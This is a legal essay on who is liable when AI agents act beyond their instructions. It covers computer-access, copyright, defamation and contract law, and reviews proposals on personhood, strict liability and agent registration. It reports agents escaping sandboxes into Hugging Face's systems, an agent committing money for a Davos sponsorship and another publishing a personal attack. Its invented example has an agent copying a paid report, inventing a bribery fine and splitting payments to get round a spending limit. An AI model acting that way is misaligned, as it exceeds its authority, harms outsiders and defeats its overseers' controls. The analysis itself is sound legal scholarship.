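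American courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew. In a 1987 case, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required for withdrawals of that size. The First Circuit allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew about the transactions and the reporting rules.

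Suppose one engineer at an AI company knows that a sandbox has an opening to the internet, and another knows that the agents tend to look for such openings. If their knowledge is combined, the company knows that an escape is likely. That would be useful in a negligence case, but it does not establish an intention to enter Hugging Face, because combining two people's partial knowledge of a risk does not show that they intended the result.

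Wilful blindness is another substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a firm copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him what it had copied. The Supreme Court treated the firm as if it had known about the patent. The Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The case was civil, but the Court borrowed the rule from criminal law.

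An AI company might meet the test for wilful blindness if its managers believed that their agents were getting into other firms' systems and switched off the logs so that nobody could confirm it. Merely failing to read the logs would not be enough. Wilful blindness is most useful on the question of authorisation, when a defendant says it did not know that access was forbidden. It is a weaker substitute for an intention to access the computer at all.

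Recklessness would be the more natural charge against a company that saw the danger and ran the test anyway, and it is enough for some offences. In the Law Commission's example of an AI system that sends investors letters containing false claims, a director who receives complaints about the letters and lets them continue may well be reckless about whether the claims are true. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "recklessly causes damage", but only if that person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

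The outcome could change once somebody learns of the access. If an engineer sees that an agent is inside another company's network and lets it continue because the results are interesting, he arguably intends the access from then on, and his employer could be guilty through him. The Singapore court in *Quoine* also considered what the programmer learned after he wrote the program. A second escape from the same sandbox would be harder to excuse than the first, although repeating a known risk is still closer to recklessness than to intent.

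### Officials who do not need to prove intent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended harm. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September 2026 that companies were describing AI agents as if they were people to escape responsibility for what the companies had caused. He argued that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

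In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the PocketOS deletion. Calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to cause harm, and he expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote the instructions and granted the access.

Ferguson's comparison is right about who should answer for an AI agent, but it describes the easy case, in which a person told the tool to do what it did. OpenAI's staff presumably told their agents to complete a test, and the agents entered Hugging Face while doing so. The dispute is over whether that is still "doing what someone told it to do". The FTC can largely avoid this question because it can treat the inadequate sandbox as the unfair practice.

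By the end of September the agency had reportedly opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation covers safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes.

In 2024 Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that the agency should not punish a developer because its customers might misuse a general-purpose tool. After he became chairman, the FTC cancelled the order. His position on AI agents is consistent with his dissent, because the 2026 incidents involved companies' own tests and actual break-ins rather than possible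 misuse by customers. But the FTC would still have to show that the break-ins injured consumers, and a breach of another technology company's servers may not have done so.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents that act outside their instructions. In October, members of Congress were drafting bills. Negligence is the most obvious basis for a lawsuit over a sandbox that fails to contain an AI agent, because it requires no intent, but courts are reluctant to compensate victims for purely financial losses.

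Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. Such logs would help a careful company defend itself. They could also give prosecutors the evidence of intent they lack. An employee who read in the logs that an agent had entered someone else's network, and let the agent keep running, could no longer claim that nobody knew.

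## When nobody asked for the specific act: one example and the proposed rules

A single office task can raise questions of copyright, contract, tort and computer access law at once. In one invented example, an employee of a Californian company that sells accounting software tells an AI agent on a Friday afternoon to prepare a briefing on a competitor and send it to the company's clients by Monday. Her employer rents the agent from an operator, which runs it on its own servers using another developer's model. The employer has connected the agent to its email system and a company payment card. The employee then goes home for the weekend.

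By Monday morning 200 clients have the briefing. In producing it, the agent did four things that nobody had asked for:

- It found a research firm's paid report, which a stranger had posted on a public web page, and attached the whole report to every email.
- It used the company card to buy a $4,000 subscription to a market data service.
- It wrote in the briefing that a regulator had fined the competitor for bribery, which was false.
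- It entered a trade association's website whose terms forbid AI agents, after ticking a box to accept those terms.

Real agents have done similar things. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked his agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Another agent published a personal attack on a software project's maintainer after the project rejected its code. The person running that agent had let it write a blog and had not reviewed the post.

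### What existing law implies

The table gives the likely results under federal and Californian law. These results are inferences, and the ones on copyright are the least certain. American courts had reached no final decision on liability in a generative AI copyright case by July 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026).

| Unrequested act | Employee | Employer | Operator | Developer | Fact that matters most |
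|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the report | Possibly liable for the emails | Probably liable for the emails | Probably liable for the download | Probably not liable | Who selected the report |
| Buying the subscription | Owes the seller nothing | Must pay | Owes the seller nothing | Owes the seller nothing | Whether the seller had reason to suspect a mistake |
| Making the accusation | Possibly liable | Probably liable | Possibly liable | Probably not liable | Whether anyone should have checked the briefing |
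| Entering the website | Probably not liable | Possibly in breach of contract | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Whether anyone knew the site forbade AI agents |

The operator's servers first downloaded the report. The operator's software had selected it, much as MP3tunes' software fetched album covers that no user had requested, so the operator probably made that copy, though it might have a fair use defence. The employer's email system then sent out 200 more copies. The employee did not choose the report, but she asked the agent to send the clients whatever it produced, so the emailed copies are easier to attribute to her and her employer than the download is. Direct infringement is a strict liability wrong, so her ignorance would not excuse her, though the research firm would presumably rather sue her employer.

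The subscription is the simplest of the four. Under UETA, the agent was the employer's tool, and a $4,000 order from a business with a valid card gives a seller no reason to suspect anything, so the employer has to pay. It might discipline the employee, but she is not a party to the contract.

Clients who read the accusation will take it as the employer's statement, because it arrived in an email under the employer's name. The competitor needs to prove only carelessness, unless it counts as a public figure. The employee was probably careless to let an unread briefing go to 200 people, and her employer is liable for her carelessness in the course of her work. The operator may have been careless too if its software could send mass emails about a named company without any check. Under AB 316, none of these defendants could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

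Entering the website was probably not a crime, because nobody at the operator intended to visit this site and, in California, breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the federal hacking law. The operator's servers did contact the site directly, unlike Perplexity's in the Amazon case, so a court could more easily find that the operator gained access. The association could sue the employer for breach of contract. By ticking the box, the agent may have bound the employer to a promise that it was already breaking. The association would struggle to prove much loss.

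### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the employee had named the report and told the agent to attach it. She would have chosen the work and asked for copies of it, so she would probably be a direct infringer, and her employer would be liable for her infringement. The operator would be in a better position than before, because under *Cox* it is contributorily liable only if it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement.

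In New York the same change could let an employee who types a request to an AI agent make the strange argument that she only gave instructions. Sagan avoided direct liability on that ground, and Meyer (2025) criticises *Sagan* for reducing volitional conduct to a bright-line test of who pressed the button. A court would probably treat the employee's typing as pressing the button, because she instructed software, whereas Sagan instructed a human being who could be the infringer.

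Now suppose that she did not name the report, but that the operator had received a warning a month earlier. The effect depends on who sent it:

- A letter from the research firm about earlier copying would barely affect liability, because direct infringement does not require knowledge and *Cox* makes knowledge insufficient for contributory infringement. It could increase the damages, which can be higher for wilful infringement.
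- A complaint from somebody whom the agent had falsely accused would make it much easier to prove that the operator was careless in not adding a check.
- A letter from the trade association telling the operator to keep its agents out could turn a harmless visit into unauthorised access. The operator could no longer easily say that it did not expect its agents to go there, although the association would still have to prove enough loss to sue under the federal Act.

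A spending limit would mainly affect the dispute between the employer and the operator. Say the employer had set a limit of $500, and the agent got round it by agreeing to eight monthly payments of $500. The seller did not know about the limit, so the employer would probably still have to pay. The employer could then claim the money from the operator if the operator had promised to enforce a limit on total spending. That claim would be weaker if the limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. The seller would have difficulty enforcing the contract if the agent had mentioned the limit while asking about prices, which a language model might well do.

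In the original example, two companies may be liable for the copying, because each made different copies. Two companies may also be liable for the accusation, because both could have been careless.

But a small change in the facts would leave nobody liable for the accusation. Suppose the briefing had accused the competitor's founder, who is a public figure. He would have to prove that a defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Nobody at any of the companies had read the sentence, and failing to check usually doesn't count as reckless disregard. If a human assistant had invented the fine, she would have known it was false and her employer would have been liable for her statement, so the employer is better off for having used software.

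The research firm could also be left without a defendant if a court accepted both that the employee had not chosen the report and that the operator's system was merely automatic.

### Making the AI system the infringer

Goodyear (2024), in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, would avoid that result by treating the AI system as the direct infringer, "as a fictitious legal person". He imagines a student, Shane, who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a love song and gets lyrics similar to Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane did not ask for Swift's song, and Anthropic did not want Claude to produce it. The system determined the words, so Goodyear concludes that the system infringed. He would make exceptions for users who set out to infringe and for developers whose systems are almost guaranteed to infringe.

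Goodyear supports this with the US Copyright Office's refusal to register AI-generated works. The Office reasons that neither the user nor the developer controls the expression enough to be its author, and he argues that they also lack the control needed to infringe. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because infringement does not require an author's control. Someone who photocopies a novel infringes without controlling any of its expression.

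An AI system has no money, so in practice compensation depends on when a person or company is secondarily liable for it. Goodyear would hold companies and users liable if they encouraged the infringement. He would also hold a developer liable under a "notice-and-revision test" if it learned of a specific problem and did not act to prevent similar infringements. In the briefing example, the agent would have infringed, but the research firm would recover nothing unless someone had encouraged the copying or ignored an earlier warning.

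The proposal in *Infringing Information Architectures* (Goodyear, 2024) counts a company's inaction as intent if the company knows of a particular infringement and its inaction is substantially certain to further it. Two years later, *Cox* held that knowingly continuing to provide a service is not enough, so American courts could not adopt the notice-and-revision test without legislation from Congress.

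A law professor at the University of Texas, replying in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law*, calls the fictional infringer a "conceptual scarecrow". Legal personality lets a company pool its investors' resources, but an AI system has none to pool. In his view, the fiction only disguises a decision to limit AI companies' liability, and it would be better to debate that limit openly. He would make companies liable for infringing output unless they had taken reasonable precautions in designing the system. He argues that waiting for complaints is too lenient because it ignores what a company could have done before launch.

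Goodyear's fiction does help when no human copied the report, because it supplies a direct infringer. The research firm could then sue an operator that had advertised its agent as a way to get paid reports for free. The fiction would also protect innocent users like Shane. But a court can achieve both results more simply by attributing unrequested copies to the operator.

### Personhood for other purposes

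Some writers would make AI systems legal persons more generally, able to own property, make contracts and be defendants. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reviews these proposals, one of which would treat an advanced AI system somewhat like a limited company and require it to carry insurance, leaving its creators liable only for egregious conduct. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed statutes ruling out personhood for AI.

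If the briefing agent were a legal person, the research firm and the competitor could sue it, and the data service could bill it. But it would own only what somebody else had given it. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* makes this point and adds that any penalty would still fall on a human owner or an insurer. Compulsory insurance would solve the payment problem, but the law can require an operator to insure its agent without making the agent a person.

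Giving an AI agent legal status would not give it a human officeholder to act through, Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Supporters of legal status for AI often point out that the law already recognises persons who are not human. Those persons, including corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the Islamic charitable endowments called waqfs, have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without such a person, and sometimes nobody can identify the human responsible for it.

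Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think personhood is unnecessary. They separate an AI system's legal status from how its conduct should be attributed. Courts could use a list of factors to decide whether to treat some of that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without giving the system any rights. In the case of the accused founder, such a rule could replace the knowledge that no human had, but it would still have to specify which company the conduct belonged to.

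### Judging people by what was reasonable

The founder's problem is that the legal test is what somebody knew, and nobody knew anything. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two substitutes for that test when an AI program is involved. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law would normally require knowledge or purpose.

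Their justification is that the law protects careless or mistaken speakers for the sake of human liberty. If journalists risked damages for every honest mistake about a politician, they might stop writing about politicians. A program does not censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin therefore see no reason to give the company behind it the same protection, and they argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

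In the briefing example, the employer would still have to pay for the subscription, because not knowing what its agent was doing would be no defense. Liability for the other acts would depend on the precautions taken. Ayres and Balkin compare a model that invents crimes to a defective product, not to a careless journalist. The founder could win against the developer or the operator by proving that the defendant had failed to test for false accusations or filter them out. Anyone who publishes a model's output would have to take reasonable steps to verify it, so the employer would probably pay as well.

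For copyright, they would give a fair use defence only to AI companies that took reasonable steps to reduce infringement, such as filtering outputs and responding to owners' requests. Their examples mostly concern text that a model learned in training, but the approach would also suit an agent that fetches documents. The operator could have made its software ask before emailing anyone else's document to 200 people. If it had, the operator might owe the research firm nothing for the download, even though the firm had still lost 200 potential sales.

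People use these programs to speak, which weakens the argument from liberty. A local newspaper might use one to summarise council records and publish a false claim about the mayor. If the duty to verify replaced the usual rule, the newspaper would lose a protection it would have had if a reporter had made the same mistake. Ayres and Balkin say the ordinary defamation rules should still apply to a human publisher, with qualifications that include this duty. They consider the duty reasonable as long as models often invent facts, and accept that it might relax as models improve. A court could limit the lower standard to claims against developers and operators, which would protect the newspaper and still help the founder.

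Presuming intent is harder to justify in criminal law. If courts presumed that an agent intended every foreseeable result, they could treat an escape from a badly built sandbox as an intentional break-in, even though Congress chose not to punish careless access under the federal hacking law. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law but work out their proposal only for defamation and copyright. The proposal is much easier to defend in those civil cases, where the consequence is damages rather than prison.

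### Finding fault in the agent's design

A standard of reasonable care requires evidence, and the employee's one-sentence instruction provides little. Mukherjee and Chang would look for it in the system itself. Under their approach, called "operational agency", a court examines three features of an AI agent as evidence about the people behind it:

- what the developer built the system to pursue, as evidence of intent;
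- what the system predicted or could have predicted, as evidence of what its developer should have foreseen;
- how its safeguards worked, as evidence of care.

The court then draws a graph. Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and each arrow represents a contribution, such as a prompt or a design choice. The court labels each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to the contribution's legal significance. No AI agent is liable, and the court uses arrows from an agent only to trace the harm back to a human decision.

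Mukherjee and Chang's example closely resembles the briefing. A user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was innocent, so her arrow is light. It would have been heavy if she had told the system to get past a competitor's access restrictions. The developer's arrow is heavy because it rewarded the system for gathering data quickly and made legal compliance a lower priority. The system even logged a high probability of infringement before it went ahead.

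Applying the method to the briefing would mean examining the operator's files. If the operator's software had flagged the report as someone else's copyrighted work and attached it anyway, the operator would bear most of the blame. The employer would bear some for giving the agent a payment card without requiring approval. The employee would bear little unless she had named the report.

This would help people who can easily be blamed for a system they barely control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been distracted. But a system's design can make distraction likely, and a graph with only one human on it would not show that.

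Operational agency cannot create a claim where the law provides none, which is its main weakness for the research firm. Mukherjee and Chang's article is dated 4 March 2026, and *Cox* superseded the cases it relies on that same month. A log full of ignored warnings would therefore not make the operator contributorily liable. It would still be useful evidence in a negligence claim, where courts already treat a manufacturer's internal safety tests as evidence of what the manufacturer should have foreseen.

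Companies might respond by building agents that record fewer warnings. Mukherjee and Chang partly address this, since they would hold a developer responsible for risks its system could have predicted, whether or not they appear in the log. They also reject the criticism that more liability would discourage innovation. They argue that uncertainty discourages it more, and that a developer would not be at fault for unforeseeable behaviour.

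Much then depends on what "unforeseeable" means. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues, as Blycha and colleagues do, that it is no excuse that the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. Anyone who has used a language model knows that it may make something up, even though nobody could have predicted the invented bribery fine.

### Where the agent left the plan

Yao also relies on the agent's records, but uses them to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The approach draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentions as parts of plans. For Bratman, two people act together only if their plans interlock, so that each means to reach the goal partly through what the other does. Two people painting a house have interlocking plans, but not if one secretly intends to paint over the other's work.

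Yao does not claim that software can share a plan in this sense. The theory serves to identify the facts that tort law already considers important, namely control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from an assigned task. A court would look at the specific harmful step and ask four questions that the log can answer:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
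3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or something that affected an outsider?

If the step was an unauthorised way of reaching the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a builder is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods, because she chose the result and left the methods to him. If the agent replaced the user's goal with a new one, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job for one's own purposes. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

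The contractor comparison applies to the briefing example because all four acts were ways of producing the briefing, and the employee set the goal but not the methods. Yao would place much of the responsibility on whoever built or ran an agent that could spend money and send claims about outsiders without asking. The employer could share that responsibility if it had knowingly given the agent a general power to buy things. If the agent had shown the employee the finished email and asked whether to send it to 200 clients, and she had clicked "yes" without reading it, more of the fault would be hers.

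The comparison omits that a homeowner can avoid liability for her builder partly because the injured neighbour can sue the builder. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao has to move the contractor's liability to the developer or operator, and nothing in the law of contractors requires that. The justification is that these companies decided what the agent could do, much like a firm that gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. That is a sensible reason to make them pay, but it is an argument about product design rather than contractors. The paper also deals with tort, and Yao does not say whether the data service gets its $4,000.

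Confirmation requests are central to the proposal, but Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through them. Yao therefore wants requests only at high-risk steps and calls for experiments to test whether they work. Because the company that keeps the log may also be the defendant, Yao argues that a court should count missing or selective records against the company that controlled them.

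### Strict liability for operators

The fault-based approaches all require an investigation, which may cost more than the research firm or the competitor has lost. Strict liability would make the operator pay for harm its agent caused, regardless of fault. The operator would recover the cost through its fees, so all its customers would pay a little. According to Yao's summary, the law professor David Vladeck thinks strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI systems. Yao accepts that it serves victims better when there is no usable record of the agent's actions.

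The rule would need to define who counts as the operator. In the briefing example, the software firm runs the agent, but the employer uses it in its own business. Blycha and colleagues discuss strict liability for the person "deploying" an agent, which could mean either company. The software firm is probably the better choice for faults in the agent, because it can correct them for every customer, but the employer is the better choice if the problem was an unlimited company card.

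Strict liability would solve the research firm's problem. The employer lost money on the subscription as a customer, not an outsider, so the rule would help the employer only if it covered customers' own financial losses. The First Amendment requires the founder to prove knowledge or recklessness, and a legislature could not simply remove that requirement. A court would first have to accept Ayres and Balkin's argument that this protection has no purpose when a program wrote the words.

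The Texas professor gives the best reason for hesitating. An AI company receives only part of its system's benefit to society, so if it had to pay for every infringing output, it would block many lawful uses to avoid a few unlawful ones. The operator in the example might stop its agent from attaching any document at all, including the employer's own price list. One reply is that copyright already imposes strict liability on anyone who directly makes a copy, and copy shops have survived. But a clerk can look at each job, whereas an operator handles millions of tasks and its filters make mistakes.

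Clifford Chance's essay on responsibility for agents suggests that those who deploy certain high-risk systems should carry compulsory insurance or pay into a common fund. The fund could compensate victims without proof of fault, as New Zealand's accident scheme does, provided the deployer had followed approved practices. The essay concedes that this would take years of international coordination and would fit awkwardly with American litigation. An agent that writes client briefings might also not count as high-risk.

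### Registering AI agents

Strict liability does not help a victim who cannot find the defendant. The trade association, for instance, might know only that an unfamiliar account had read its pages. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system as a legal object linked to at least one identified person or company. The registration would include machine-readable legal documents setting out what the agent may do. Software would check the agent's actions against these documents while it worked, and the responsible person or company could withdraw the agent's authority.

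Registration would help most with the subscription and the website. Before taking the order, the data service could have checked whether the agent had a spending limit. The agent could not then have hidden the limit by making eight small payments, and the service could not have claimed not to know about it. The association's website could have turned the agent away or identified who was responsible for the visit. Registration would do less about the report and the accusation, because software would have to recognise that the report was protected and the accusation false.

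*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such agents would face the same problem, because an agent can refuse to break a law only if it recognises that its next step would break it.

The registered person would be the obvious one to sue, but registration alone does not make that person liable or guarantee that they can pay. A cautious operator might register its agents in the name of a subsidiary with no assets, so the scheme would need to require insurance or a minimum level of capital.

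A more basic objection is that the people most likely to cause serious harm will not register. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits. They propose that businesses admit only registered agents, which would give honest users a reason to register and leave the rest with fewer businesses to deal with. This works for banks and large shops, which can insist on proof of identity. An ordinary website may not notice that its visitor is an agent, and even Amazon had trouble keeping Comet out.

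Sometimes everybody knows whose agent it was. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation over several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A register would not help decide that case, which depends on whether the safeguards were good enough.
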